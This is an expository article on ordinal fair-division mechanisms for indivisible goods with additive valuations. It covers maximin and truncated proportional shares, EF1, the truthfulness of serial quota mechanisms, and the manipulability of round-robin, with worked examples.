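# Ordinal mechanisms for fair allocation: consistent rankings, truthfulness and approximate fairness for additive valuations

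## Goods, additive values and fair shares

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who have equal claims to them but different tastes. Mathematical work on it began in the 1940s with Hugo Steinhaus and the problem of cutting a cake, and most of the classic work dealt with resources that, like cake, can be cut anywhere. But seats in a university course and the contents of a dead relative's house come in whole units, so a fair allocation may not exist. The survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a single valuable item, where every allocation is unfair to whoever goes without it.

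An ordinal mechanism divides indivisible goods using only each person's ranking of them, from best to worst. Fairness is difficult to achieve because people's preferences are usually richer than a ranking, and the outcome has to be fair according to values that nobody has reported.

### The model

A problem consists of m goods and n agents, the people who share them. Agent i has a valuation v_i, which assigns a non-negative number to every bundle, or set of goods. The valuation is additive, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of the values of its goods. This is a strong assumption, because it rules out a pair of shoes being worth more than the two shoes separately, or a second piano being worth less than the first. But it makes valuations much shorter to describe. Twenty goods form more than a million bundles, and an additive valuation needs only twenty numbers to value them all. Halpern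 and Shah (2021) note in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* that popular tools such as the website Spliddit adopted additive values because they are so much easier to collect.

An allocation gives each good to exactly one agent, and agents cannot compensate one another with money. Each agent's values are private, and the model assumes no probability distribution over them. Babaioff and Frosh (2026) call such a model prior-free in *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*. A guarantee in this model has to hold for every combination of valuations.

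A mechanism is a rule, fixed in advance, that turns the agents' reports into an allocation. A report is a dominant strategy if it serves the agent at least as well as any other report would, whatever the others report. A mechanism is truthful if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. Write A_i(v_i, v_−i) for the bundle that agent i receives when she reports v_i and the others report v_−i. Truthfulness then requires

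v_i(A_i(v_i, v_−i)) ≥ v_i(A_i(v_i′, v_−i))

for every agent, every true valuation v_i, every alternative report v_i′ and every v_−i. The true valuation stands on both sides, because the agent judges by her real tastes what a lie would bring her. (Where a mechanism draws lots, truthfulness in expectation compares expected values instead.)

Cut-and-choose, the familiar procedure for two people, fails this test. The mechanism splits the goods into the two bundles that are most nearly equal by the first agent's reported values, and the second agent gets whichever bundle she prefers. Suppose the first agent values goods a, b, c and d at 5, 4, 3 and 0, and the second values them at 1, 1, 10 and 0. If both report honestly, the bundles are {a, d} and {b, c}. The second agent takes {b, c}, and the first gets goods worth 5 to her. But if the first agent reports that c is worth 9, as much as a and b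 together, the bundles become {c} and {a, b, d}. The second agent takes {c}, and the first gets goods worth 9 to her.

Lies like this matter for fairness as well as strategy. Ma, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee*, describe a company that divides scarce servers among its teams. A team with a slower but workable alternative claims to have none. The manager cannot check this claim, so the division is fair according to the reports, but the honest team loses out.

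### Three measures of a fair share

No allocation rule can always guarantee each agent her proportional share, v_i(M)/n, where M is the set of all goods, although this is the obvious guarantee to want. If two agents both value a single indivisible good, one of them gets nothing.

Eric Budish proposed a more modest benchmark in 2011, the maximin share (MMS). The agent imagines splitting the goods into n bundles, knowing that she will receive the worst of them. Her MMS is the value of that worst bundle when she makes the split as well as she can:

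MMS_i = max over partitions (P_1, …, P_n) of min_j v_i(P_j).

If all n agents had the same valuation, the MMS would be the most that an allocation could guarantee to every agent. Finding the MMS is NP-hard, so no fast method works on every input unless P = NP. Even with two agents, it requires splitting a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as equal as possible.

Babaioff, Ezra and Feige (2021), in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fair-Share Allocations*, introduced a third benchmark that avoids this problem, the truncated proportional share (TPS). A single very valuable good inflates everyone's proportional share, though only one agent can have it. So they cap it. The TPS is the largest number t for which

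(1/n) · Σ_g min(v_i(g), t) = t,

where the sum runs over all goods g. The same number comes out of a recursion. Let g* be the agent's most valuable good. Then

TPS_n(v, M) = min( v(M)/n, TPS_{n−1}(v, M without g*) ), with TPS_1(v, S) = v(S).

The truncated proportional share (TPS) is the smaller of an equal share of everything and the share the other agents could expect if one agent left with the best good. An agent can calculate it by hand after sorting the goods by value. Babaioff and colleagues work through a case with four agents and goods worth 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The proportional share is 20/4 = 5, which is less than the value of the best good. Removing that good and one agent gives a share of 14/3, which is less than the value of the good worth 5. Removing that good and another agent gives 9/2 = 4.5. No remaining good is worth more than this, so the TPS is 4.5.

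Two agents are enough to pull the three measures apart.

| Values of the goods | Agents | MMS | TPS | Proportional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

With values 5, 4, 3 and 0, the best split puts the 5 in one bundle and the 4 and 3 in the other, so the MMS is 5. No good is worth more than the proportional share of 6, so the cap has no effect and the TPS is also 6. An agent with values 10, 1 and 1 has the same total of 12, but her best split puts the two small goods together, so her MMS is 2. The recursion also gives a TPS of min(6, 1 + 1) = 2. She can reach her proportional share of 6 only if she gets the large good.

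The order in the table, MMS ≤ TPS ≤ proportional share, holds in general. The second inequality holds because capping the goods' values cannot raise their total. The first holds because, if every good is capped at the MMS, each of the n bundles in the agent's best partition is still worth at least the MMS. Either the bundle contains a good that reached the cap, which alone is worth the MMS, or the cap left the bundle unchanged. The capped goods are therefore worth at least n · MMS in total, so the largest t that balances the equation is at least the MMS. A mechanism that secures some fraction of the TPS thus secures at least the same fraction of the MMS.

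Babaioff and colleagues show that the MMS is always at least n/(2n−1) of the TPS, which is more than half. With two agents and three goods worth 1 each, the TPS is 1.5 and the MMS is 1, so the bound is met exactly. This is also the largest fraction of the TPS that any method can guarantee to every agent.

### Envy up to one good

Fairness can also be defined by comparing an agent's bundle with what the others got, rather than with a private benchmark such as her proportional share. An allocation is envy-free if no agent values another's bundle above her own. With additive values, every envy-free allocation gives each agent her proportional share, so none exists in the single-good example either.

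The usual relaxation is envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). An allocation is EF1 if, whenever agent i envies agent j, removing some single good from j's bundle would end the envy. The idea is implicit in work by Lipton and colleagues from 2004, and Budish defined it formally in 2011. A simple way to achieve EF1 is round-robin, in which the agents take turns in a fixed order and each picks her favourite remaining good. The survey by Amanatidis and colleagues gives the short proof. Of any two agents, the earlier one in the order picks first in every round, so she does not envy the later one. The later agent may envy the earlier one, but if the first good the earlier agent took is removed, the later agent made each of her picks before the earlier agent's next one, so the envy ends.

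EF1 can be a weak guarantee when a few goods are worth much more than the rest. If four agents have identical values for three goods worth 4 each and four goods worth 1 each, everyone's MMS is 4, since the four small goods together make a bundle worth 4. In round-robin, the first three agents take the large goods, the fourth takes a small one, and the remaining small goods go to the first three. The fourth agent gets 1, a quarter of her MMS. The allocation is still EF1, because each of the others holds 4 + 1, and removing the large good leaves only 1. Babaioff and colleagues use instances of this type, for any number n of agents, to show that the "up to one good" approach can leave someone with about 1/n of her MMS.

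### What is possible when values are known

Suppose the organiser knows everyone's values and nobody lies. Cut-and-choose then gives each of two agents her full MMS. For three agents, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang found an instance in which every allocation gives at least one agent less than her MMS. An allocation is α-MMS if it gives every agent at least α times her MMS, and the question since then has been how large an α one can guarantee.

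The maximin share guarantee rose from 2/3 to 3/4, then to slightly above 3/4, and then to 10/13. The best known guarantee for any number of agents is now 7/9, which Huang and Zhou (2025) proved in *A Strongly Polynomial-Time 7/9-Approximation Algorithm for Maximin Share Allocations*. They also verified their main results in the proof assistant Lean. Babaioff and Frosh list higher guarantees for small groups, 11/12 for three agents and 4/5 for four.

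In November 2026, Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *(1-ε)-MMS Allocations*, and Feige and Grinberg, in *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents*, independently proved that the fraction tends to 1 as the number of agents n grows. For every ε > 0, a (1−ε)-MMS allocation exists once n is large enough, regardless of the number of goods.

In *Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations*, Ezra and Garbuz (2026) constructed instances for every sufficiently large n in which every allocation still leaves some agent short of her MMS by a fraction of order 1/(log n)². Their instance with four agents and eleven goods rules out any universal guarantee above 20/21. The bound that Lin and colleagues proved on the shortfall also shrinks slowly, like (log log n / log n)^(1/8), so 7/9 is still the benchmark for other methods when there are five or fifty agents.

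### Three kinds of information, and the case for rankings

All of these algorithms take the values as given. In *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016) asked what happens when the agents supply the information and may misreport it. They distinguish three models.

- In the cardinal model, each agent reports a value for every good.
- In the ordinal model, each agent reports only a ranking. An honest ranking is one that is consistent with her values, meaning that it never places a good before another that she values strictly more.
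- In the public rankings model, the organiser already knows each agent's ranking, and the agents report values that must agree with it. This suits goods so distinct that their order of merit is plain to everyone.

Agents have additive values in all three models, and those values determine whether the outcome is fair. Halpern and Shah treat rankings as partial information about an underlying valuation and ask how much is lost without the rest. Some early work on fair division instead let agents rank all the bundles in nearly any order and assumed no numerical values behind the ranking.

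A truthful mechanism for the ordinal model also works in the cardinal model once the reported values are converted into rankings. A truthful mechanism for the cardinal model also works when rankings are public, as long as it ignores any agent whose reported values contradict her known ranking. Both conversions preserve the guaranteed fraction of the MMS, so among truthful mechanisms, the ordinal model never allows a better guarantee than the other two. Knowing the rankings in advance helps because agents have fewer ways to misreport their values.

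One reason to ask people for rankings instead of numerical values is that numbers are hard to produce. Most people can say that they would rather have the piano than the desk, but few can say that it is worth 2.3 desks. Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis point out that people may also be reluctant to reveal their values in full. Rankings are also short. In *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation*, Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag (2026) put the combined length of all n rankings at the order of nm log m bits, however many digits the values have. The running time of their ranking-based mechanism depends only on n and m.

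Asking agents to report m numbers also gives them many subtle ways to profit from misreporting, which Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis offer as a reason to ask for less information. If agents report only a ranking, they can no longer lie by changing the numbers while keeping their order. They can still rank a good too high or too low, and whether this benefits them depends on the mechanism.

Comparisons between bundles give more information than a ranking of single goods but less than full values. Someone who ranks a above b and b above c, for example, has not yet said whether she prefers a to b and c together. The algorithm of Lin and colleagues only needs to ask people which of two bundles they prefer, and for a fixed ε the number of questions grows polynomially. It assumes honest answers, but it shows that near-perfect fairness in large groups does not require numerical values.

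## What a consistent ranking reveals and what it hides

An ordinal mechanism asks for a strict order. The agent has to put one good first, another second and so on, even if she likes some of them equally. Babaioff and colleagues write the condition for consistency with an additive valuation v in symbols: for every two goods x and y,

v(x) > v(y) implies that x comes before y.

If e_1, e_2, …, e_m are the goods in ranked order, this is the same as v(e_1) ≥ v(e_2) ≥ … ≥ v(e_m). Values can stay the same down the list but never rise.

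An agent who values no two goods equally has only one consistent ranking. Ties create more, because tied goods may come in any order. In an example by Amanatidis and colleagues, one agent values two goods at 1/2 each and three others at 1/3 each. She can order the first two in 2 ways and the other three in 6 ways, so she has 12 consistent rankings and can honestly report any of them.

In *Fair Assignment of Indivisible Objects under Ordinal Preferences*, Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues (2013) instead let agents rank goods as equal, and a valuation fits a ranking only if both have exactly the same ties. An agent with tied values then has only one honest report, but no valuation with ties fits a strict ranking.

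### The valuations behind one ranking

Let d_k = v(e_k) − v(e_{k+1}) be the drop in value from the k-th good to the next, and let d_m = v(e_m). Consistency requires only that no drop is negative. Any m non-negative numbers can serve as the drops, because they determine the values through v(e_k) = d_k + d_{k+1} + … + d_m. So infinitely many valuations fit each ranking, and they differ in much more than scale.

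With four goods, the values (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (8, 4, 2, 1) all fit the same ranking. An agent with the values (1, 0, 0, 0) cares only about getting the top good, and one with (1, 1, 1, 1) cares only about how many goods she gets. For an agent with (8, 4, 2, 1), each good is worth more than all the lower-ranked goods together. *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) uses such powers of two to show that lexicographic preferences, which compare bundles by the best good on which they differ, are a special case of additive ones. An ordinal mechanism cannot distinguish these three agents if they submit the same ranking.

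### Comparing bundles by counting

Some comparisons between bundles come out the same under every consistent valuation. Let c_k(S) be the number of the agent's top k goods that bundle S contains. Then

v(S) ≥ v(T) for every consistent additive v exactly when c_k(S) ≥ c_k(T) for every k from 1 to m.

With four goods, the counts for some two-good bundles are:

| Bundle | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 |
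|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1st, 3rd} | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {1st, 4th} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| {2nd, 3rd} | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {2nd, 4th} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The bundle {1st, 3rd} is at least as good as the other three, since no count in its row is lower than the corresponding count in theirs. Likewise, {2nd, 4th} is never better than any of the others.

To prove the test, note that good e_j is worth the sum of the drops from d_j to d_m. The drop d_k therefore enters the value of S once for every good that S has among the top k, which gives v(S) = Σ_k d_k · c_k(S). Subtracting the same expression for T gives

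v(S) − v(T) = Σ_k d_k · (c_k(S) − c_k(T)).

No drop is negative, so if S is never behind in the counts, it is worth at least as much as T. If S is behind for some k, T is worth more under the valuation that gives 1 to each of the top k goods and 0 to the rest. This valuation is consistent with the ranking, and under it S is worth c_k(S) and T is worth c_k(T). Adding tiny amounts to the values can break all the ties without reversing this comparison, so the test also works under the stricter definition that Aziz and colleagues use.

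Aziz and colleagues prove that S passes the test against T exactly when one can match each good in T with its own good in S that the agent ranks at least as high. If S passes, matching best with best, second-best with second-best and so on always works. If the j-th best good in T is the agent's k-th favourite overall, then S has at least j goods among her top k, so the j-th best good in S ranks at least as high. S is therefore certain to be at least as good as T if one can build it from T by exchanging goods for better ones and adding extra goods.

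The table also contains two bundles, {1st, 4th} and {2nd, 3rd}, that the ranking alone does not order. {1st, 4th} is ahead by one in the first column and behind by one in the third, so the difference in value is d_1 − d_3. The agent prefers {1st, 4th} if the drop from her first good to her second is larger than the drop from her third to her fourth. If the values are (10, 5, 4, 1), these drops are 5 and 3, and she prefers {1st, 4th}, which is worth 11, to {2nd, 3rd}, which is worth 9. If the values are (6, 5, 4, 1), the ranking is the same but the drops are 1 and 3, and she prefers {2nd, 3rd}, which is still worth 9, to {1st, 4th}, which is now worth 7.

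*Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* (2017) proposes resolving such cases by assuming that the drops in value never get larger further down the list. Then d_1 is at least d_3, and {1st, 4th} is always at least as good as {2nd, 3rd}. But the assumption excludes an agent with the values (6, 5, 4, 1), who has three goods she likes about equally and one she barely wants.

Without an assumption like this, the rankings may not determine whether an allocation is fair. An allocation is necessarily fair if it is fair under all additive valuations consistent with the rankings, and possibly fair if each agent has at least one consistent valuation under which it is fair. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, one agent ranks the goods a, b, c, d and receives {a, d}, while the other ranks them b, c, a, d and receives {b, c}. The second agent has her two favourite goods, so she cannot be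 envious. The first is envious if her values for a, b, c, d are (6, 5, 4, 1) but not if they are (10, 5, 4, 1), so the allocation is possibly but not necessarily envy-free.

Necessary fairness is often impossible. An agent's values might be (1, 0, …, 0), so an allocation can be necessarily proportional only if every agent gets her top good, which cannot happen if two agents have the same favourite. Possible fairness is a weak guarantee, since an agent's actual values may not be the ones that make the allocation fair. Ordinal mechanisms therefore usually aim for a fraction of each agent's maximin share, although no ranking-based rule can guarantee a constant fraction for every number of agents.

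### Lotteries

The same test works when the outcome is random. With additive values, the expected value of a lottery depends only on the probability p_j with which the agent receives each good e_j. The sum P_k = p_1 + … + p_k, which is the expected number of top-k goods she receives, replaces the count c_k. Her expected value is Σ_k d_k · P_k, and the same proof applies. One lottery is worth at least as much as another under every consistent valuation exactly when none of its sums P_k is smaller than the other's. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. If each agent receives exactly one good, P_k is her probability of getting one of her k favourites.

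Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent gets {1st, 4th} or {2nd, 3rd}. She receives each good with probability 1/2, so the running sums of these probabilities are 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 2. Her ranking guarantees that the toss is at least as good for her as {2nd, 4th} and no better than {1st, 3rd}, but it doesn't determine whether she prefers the toss to {1st, 4th}. A toss between {1st, 2nd} and {3rd, 4th} has the same sums, so an agent who maximizes expected value is indifferent between the two tosses. Dominance compares lotteries only by expected value, so it doesn't account for the risk that the second toss leaves her with her two worst goods.

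*Probabilistic Assignment* (Cho, 2013) credits Bogomolnaia and Moulin with bringing stochastic dominance into random assignment, the problem of giving each agent one object by lottery. Allan Gibbard had in effect used it for voting in 1977. *A new solution to the random assignment problem* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2001) defines a random assignment as ordinally efficient if no other assignment stochastically dominates it. Bogomolnaia and Moulin assumed strict preferences. *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2004) develops an algorithm similar to theirs for agents who may be indifferent between objects.

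### Truthfulness with rankings

For the ordinal model, Amanatidis and colleagues adapt the definition of truthfulness. Let ≽_i be any ranking consistent with agent i's values v_i. A mechanism A is truthful if

v_i(A_i(≽_i, ≽_−i)) ≥ v_i(A_i(≽_i′, ≽_−i))

for every other ranking ≽_i′ she could submit and all rankings ≽_−i of the other agents. Since infinitely many valuations share the ranking ≽_i, the honest report has to be the best one for all of them at once. The counting test reduces this to a finite check. For every k, the bundle she gets by being honest must contain at least as many of her top k goods as any bundle she could get by lying.

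Suppose a mechanism gives an agent {a, d} if she ranks a first and {b, c} otherwise, and gives the remaining goods to someone else. An agent whose true ranking is a, b, c, d does best by reporting it if her values are (10, 5, 4, 1), but if they are (6, 5, 4, 1), she gains by moving b to the top. The mechanism is therefore not truthful, even though many agents would have no reason to lie.

The definition also covers ties. If two rankings are both consistent with an agent's values, each must give her at least as much value as the other. Both therefore give her the same value, and she can rank tied goods in any order. Serial quota mechanisms, in which each agent takes one turn and picks a fixed number of goods, are truthful in this sense.

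For lotteries, the corresponding requirement is that the honest report's lottery stochastically dominates every lottery the agent could get by lying. Cho studied this condition for agents with strict preferences who each receive one object, and found it is enough to check lies that swap two neighbouring objects in the true ranking. With 15 objects there are more than a trillion possible rankings but only 14 such swaps. Cho also showed that it is enough to check two extreme types of agent, one that cares above all about getting the best objects and one that cares above all about avoiding the worst. If neither type can gain by lying, whatever their true ranking, then no agent with values between these extremes can gain either.

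### Running an ordinal mechanism on reported values

Amanatidis and colleagues use this definition to prove that if an ordinal mechanism A is truthful, so is the cardinal mechanism B that converts reported values into rankings and runs A on them. B can order goods with equal reported values by any fixed rule, such as alphabetical order.

An agent who reports her true values gives A a consistent ranking. If she reports false values that leave the order unchanged, her bundle stays the same. If the false values change the order, she is in effect submitting a different ranking to A, and she cannot gain from that because A is truthful. A's fairness guarantee also holds for B because both produce the same allocation, and an agent's maximin share depends only on her true values.

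This argument works only if every consistent ranking is optimal, not just one of them. Suppose an agent values goods a and b equally, but A would give her a better bundle if she ranked b first. Breaking the tie alphabetically would put a first, so she could gain by reporting a slightly higher value for b.

The construction cannot be reversed, because rankings do not contain the numbers that a cardinal mechanism needs. A designer could make up numbers, such as 4, 3, 2 and 1 points for an agent's four goods in order. *Fair Allocation based on Diminishing Differences* criticises the assumption behind such scores that all agents attach the same values to the same ranks. With these points, {1st, 4th} and {2nd, 3rd} both score 5, but an agent with the values (6, 5, 4, 1) values the first bundle at 7 and the second at 9, so an allocation that is fair by points may not be fair by her values.

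### Rankings of bundles

In economics, "ordinal preferences" often means a ranking of all bundles, not just of single goods. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (2024) uses "ordinal model" in this sense, for agents with strict preferences over bundles. With three goods, a ranking of the goods alone leaves only one comparison between bundles open, which is whether the best good is worth more than the other two together. With four goods, it leaves six comparisons between non-overlapping bundles open, and additive values can resolve them in 14 ways, not counting ties.

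Some rankings of bundles do not come from additive values. If someone with additive values prefers one bundle to another, she still prefers it after the same extra goods are added to both. *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (Chevyrev, Searles and Slinko, 2011) studies rankings with this property, called de Finetti's axiom. With five or more goods, some rankings satisfy the axiom even though no additive values produce them.

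Responsive preferences, a broader class than additive ones, require that replacing a good in a bundle with a better one always improves the bundle. A person with responsive preferences might prefer the piano to the desk and lamp together, but prefer the desk and lamp once she also has the rug, which additive values rule out. The counting test still works for responsive preferences over goods, because the pairing argument relies only on swapping goods for better ones and adding extra goods.

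### Two other meanings of "ordinal"

Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi (2021), in *Ordinal Maximin Share Approximation for Goods*, study a different benchmark, the ℓ-out-of-d maximin share. This is the highest value an agent can secure by splitting the goods into d bundles and receiving the ℓ worst of them. The ordinary maximin share for n agents is the 1-out-of-n share. Increasing d makes the share smaller and easier to guarantee. They prove that there is always an allocation that gives every agent her 1-out-of-⌊3n/2⌋ share.

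One objection to guaranteeing agents a fraction of their maximin share is that tiny changes in value can affect which bundles are acceptable. For example, Alice is one of three agents and values four goods at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her maximin share is 40, so the first good gives her exactly three quarters of it. If the value of the third good rises slightly above 40, her maximin share rises too, and the first good is then worth less than three quarters of it. Her 1-out-of-4 share stays at 30, so the first good still meets it.

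Hosseini and colleagues call this approach ordinal because the acceptable bundles depend only on how the agent ranks bundles. A ranking of the individual goods is not enough to identify the acceptable bundles. If one of two agents has the values (10, 5, 4, 1), her 1-out-of-2 share is 10 and her top good alone reaches it. If her values are instead (6, 5, 4, 1), her share is 7 and her top good alone falls short.

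*Fair Shares* (Babaioff and Feige, 2022) defines "ordinal maximin shares", which use ranks in another way. Each share has a list of allowed partitions, which specify only the ranks of the goods in each bundle. For two agents and four goods, the list might contain just {1st, 3rd} and {2nd, 4th}, the split that results from taking turns. The agent uses her numerical values to find the value of the worst bundle in each allowed partition, and her share is the highest of these values. With this list, an agent with the values (10, 5, 4, 1) has a share of 6, while one with (10, 8, 4, 1) has a share of 9, although their rankings are the same. The ordinary maximin share is the member of this family whose list contains every partition.

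Babaioff and Feige are interested in these shares because they are all self-maximizing, meaning that an agent gets the best possible guarantee by reporting her true values. The proportional share lacks this property when there are three or more agents. Suppose one of three agents values four goods at 5, 4, 4 and 2. Her proportional share is 5, so she might receive only the good worth 5. If she reports 4, 4, 4 and 3 instead, her share is still 5, but no single good reaches it. She must then receive at least two goods, which are worth at least 6 to her. A self-maximizing share removes this incentive, but an agent who knows how the mechanism chooses among acceptable bundles may still gain from a false report.

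## Serial quota mechanisms and why any consistent ranking is a dominant strategy

In a serial quota mechanism, no false report can help an agent, however much she knows about the others. Before anyone reports, the organiser fixes the order of the agents and each agent's quota, the number of goods she will receive. Each agent then receives her full quota in a single turn. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* traces these mechanisms to work by Pápai.

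Number the agents 1 to n in picking order, and let q_i be agent i's quota. The quotas add up to m, so every good finds an owner. Let R be the set of goods still available, which at the start is all of them. Then, for i = 1, 2, …, n in turn, the mechanism

- gives agent i the q_i goods in R that come first in her ranking, and
- removes those goods from R.

Xiao and Ling (2019) give an example with three agents and five goods in *Algorithms for Manipulating Sequential Allocation*. With quotas of 2, 1 and 2, a serial quota mechanism turns their rankings into this allocation:

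| Agent | Ranking | Quota | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | 2 | a, b |
| 2 | e, b, d, c, a | 1 | e |
| 3 | c, b, e, d, a | 2 | c, d |

By agent 3's turn, her second and third choices are gone, so she gets her first and fourth. The agents could just as well pick in person, but collecting rankings lets the organiser pick for them. In the unit-quota mechanism, the first n − 1 agents each have a quota of 1, and the last agent takes the remaining m − n + 1 goods.

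### Why honesty is always best

An agent has an additive valuation v and a quota of q, and the other agents may report anything.

1. The set R that she finds at her turn does not depend on her report. The agents before her pick by their own rankings, and nobody's report affects the order or the quotas. Whatever she reports, she will receive exactly q goods from this same set.

2. The first q goods of R in a consistent ranking are worth at least as much as any other q goods of R. One can turn any other choice into this one by exchanging goods for ones she ranks higher, and with additive values no such exchange makes the bundle worse.

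3. Ties cost her nothing. Step 2 applies to every consistent ranking, so they all give her the same value. If R contains goods worth 5, 4, 4 and 1 and her quota is 2, she gets 9 whichever of the tied goods she puts first.

4. She receives nothing after her turn. What she takes may change what later agents get, but none of that comes back to her.

A consistent ranking therefore gives her the best q goods in R, and no other report can do better. It is a dominant strategy.

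The proof does not depend on the agent's position in the order or on the size of q, so the same ranking is best for her in every position and with every quota. The organiser can therefore draw the order by lot even after collecting the rankings. To form her ranking, an agent only needs to know which of any two goods she prefers.

### Quotas that depend on reports, and goods that work together

Step 1 needs an order and quotas that the agent cannot influence. Suppose agent 1 picks two of four goods and agent 2 gets the rest. To compensate agent 2 for going second, the organiser lets agent 1 pick only one good if both agents report the same favourite. Agent 1 values goods a, b, c and d at 5, 4, 3 and 0, and agent 2 ranks a first. An honest ranking gives agent 1 only a, worth 5. If she moves b to the top, the reported favourites differ, and she gets both a and b, worth 9.

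Making the agents' order depend on their reports causes the same problem. Babaioff and colleagues consider ordering agents by how many of their top n goods fall short of a certain value, but point out that agents might then misreport this number to get a better place.

However, an earlier agent's choices can safely influence the order of later agents. If agent 1 picks one good and her choice determines whether agent 2 or agent 3 goes next, nobody gains by lying, because agent 1 already has her good and the other two cannot affect her choice.

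Step 2 requires additive values, or at least values under which replacing a good with a better one always improves a bundle. Suppose an agent with a quota of 2 values a hat at 3 and a left and a right shoe at 1 each, but the pair of shoes at 10. Her honest ranking starts with the hat, so she receives the hat and one shoe, worth 4 to her if their values add up. Ranking the shoes first would have given her the pair.

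The problem here comes from ranking single goods. If the agent chose her two goods directly, she would take the shoes and have no reason to misrepresent her preferences. The unit-quota mechanism avoids the problem even with rankings, because an agent who gets only one good needs to know only which good she likes best, and the last agent makes no choice.

### Round-robin

The proof also fails when agents have several turns, because what an agent takes on her first turn affects what the others leave for her second. The best-known example is round-robin, in which the agents repeatedly pick one good each in a fixed order.

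Let agent 1 again value a, b, c and d at 5, 4, 3 and 0, and let agent 2 rank them b, c, a, d. If both rank honestly, agent 1 takes a, agent 2 takes b, agent 1 takes c and agent 2 gets d. Agent 1 values her bundle {a, c} at 8. The table lists the best she can do after each possible first pick.

| Agent 1's first pick | Agent 2's reply | Agent 1's second pick | Value to agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | 8 |
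| b | c | a | 9 |
| c | b | a | 8 |
| d | b | a | 5 |

Agent 1's best report puts b first. Agent 2 won't pick a until b and c are gone, so agent 1 can leave it until her second turn. By the counting test, {a, b} is at least as good for her as {a, c} under every valuation that fits her ranking, not only the one used here.

But the same lie can leave agent 1 worse off. If agent 2 ranks the goods a, b, c, d, honest picking still gives agent 1 a value of 8. If she takes b first, agent 2 takes a, and she ends up with b and c, worth 7. She must pick a first to get 8 against this opponent and b first to get 9 against the other, so no report is best against both and she has no dominant strategy.

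A serial quota mechanism with a quota of two goods per agent would give agent 1 the bundle {a, b} for honest reporting. Xiao and Ling's rankings show the same contrast. Suppose agent 1 picks one good at the start and one at the end, and in between agent 2 picks one good and agent 3 picks two. If agent 1 ranks the goods honestly, she gets a and d. If she ranks b first, she gets a and b, the same bundle she got by ranking honestly when she made both picks in a single turn.

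### EF1 from rankings alone

Round-robin can be manipulated, but it produces an EF1 allocation from honest rankings, without any numerical values. After the envied agent's first good is removed, each of his remaining goods can be matched with a different good that the other agent picked earlier. She ranks her good above his because both were available when she picked. This holds for any values consistent with her ranking, so the allocation is necessarily EF1.

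The argument also works if the order changes from round to round, as long as every agent picks once in each complete round and at most once in a final incomplete one. Only the envious agent needs to be honest, so an honest agent keeps this protection even when the others lie. In the example, agent 1's lie leaves agent 2 with c and d instead of b and d. But if b is removed from agent 1's bundle, only a remains, and agent 2 ranks c above a.

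### How much a lie can gain

The incentive ratio of a mechanism is the largest factor by which a lie can multiply an agent's value, over all possible valuations and reports. A truthful mechanism has a ratio of 1. Xiao and Ling proved that under round-robin, or any other fixed sequence of turns, an agent who ranks honestly gets at least half the value that her best lie would bring.

They also showed that no better bound is possible. Suppose two agents divide three goods, with agent 1 picking first and last. Agent 1 values the goods at 1, 1 − ε and ε, where ε is a small positive number, and agent 2 likes the second good best and the first good least. Honest picking gives agent 1 the first and third goods, worth 1 + ε. If she starts with the second good instead, agent 2 takes the third and she also gets the first, for a total of 2 − ε. As ε shrinks, the ratio of the two totals approaches 2.

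At ε = 0, agent 1 values the first two goods equally, so both rankings are honest, but one gives her a value of 1 and the other a value of 2. So in round-robin, an agent may need to know what the others want to break a tie well.

Tao and Yang (2023), in *Fair and Almost Truthful Mechanisms for Additive Valuations and Beyond*, prove the bound of 2 for round-robin by comparing two runs of the mechanism, one with the agent's honest report and one with her lie. On each of her turns, the proof considers the good she picks in each run. If either good has not been matched on an earlier turn, it is worth at most as much to her as the current honest pick, and the proof matches it to that pick. Goods matched earlier keep their match. When another agent's choice differs between the runs, at most one good replaces another and takes over its match. In the end, every good she gets by lying is matched to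 a good in her honest bundle that is worth at least as much, and no good in that bundle is matched to more than two goods. The lie can therefore at most double her value. In the four-good example, agent 1's lie gets her a and b, and the proof matches both to a, her first honest pick. When she takes a on her second turn, it keeps that match, although her honest pick on that turn would have been c, which is worth less.

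Tao and Yang show that the ratio is at least 1.5 for every deterministic mechanism that always achieves EF1, or that guarantees any fixed fraction of EF1 above one half. (A fraction of one half would mean that each agent values her own bundle at least half as much as any other agent's bundle after some good is removed from it.) This bound does not rule out a mechanism that is as fair as round-robin but less open to manipulation.

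The factor of 2 also depends on how values combine. If a bundle is worth the product of its goods' values instead of the sum, every mechanism that guarantees even a small fraction of EF1 has an infinite ratio. Tao and Yang study submodular valuations, under which a good adds less to a bundle the more the agent already has. For these valuations, a version of round-robin in which each agent picks the good that adds most to her bundle has a ratio of n.

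Agents may also lie together. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (2025) shows that when c agents coordinate their reports under round-robin, they cannot all multiply their values by more than c + 1.

Finding a profitable lie takes effort as well as knowledge of the other agents' rankings. Computing the best lie is NP-hard when the number of agents can vary. For any fixed number of agents, Xiao and Ling give an algorithm that takes on the order of (m + 1)^(n+4) steps for m goods and n agents. With 20 goods, this is about 1.8 billion steps for three agents and more than three billion billion for ten. These are worst-case figures, though, and the lie in the four-good example can be found by hand.

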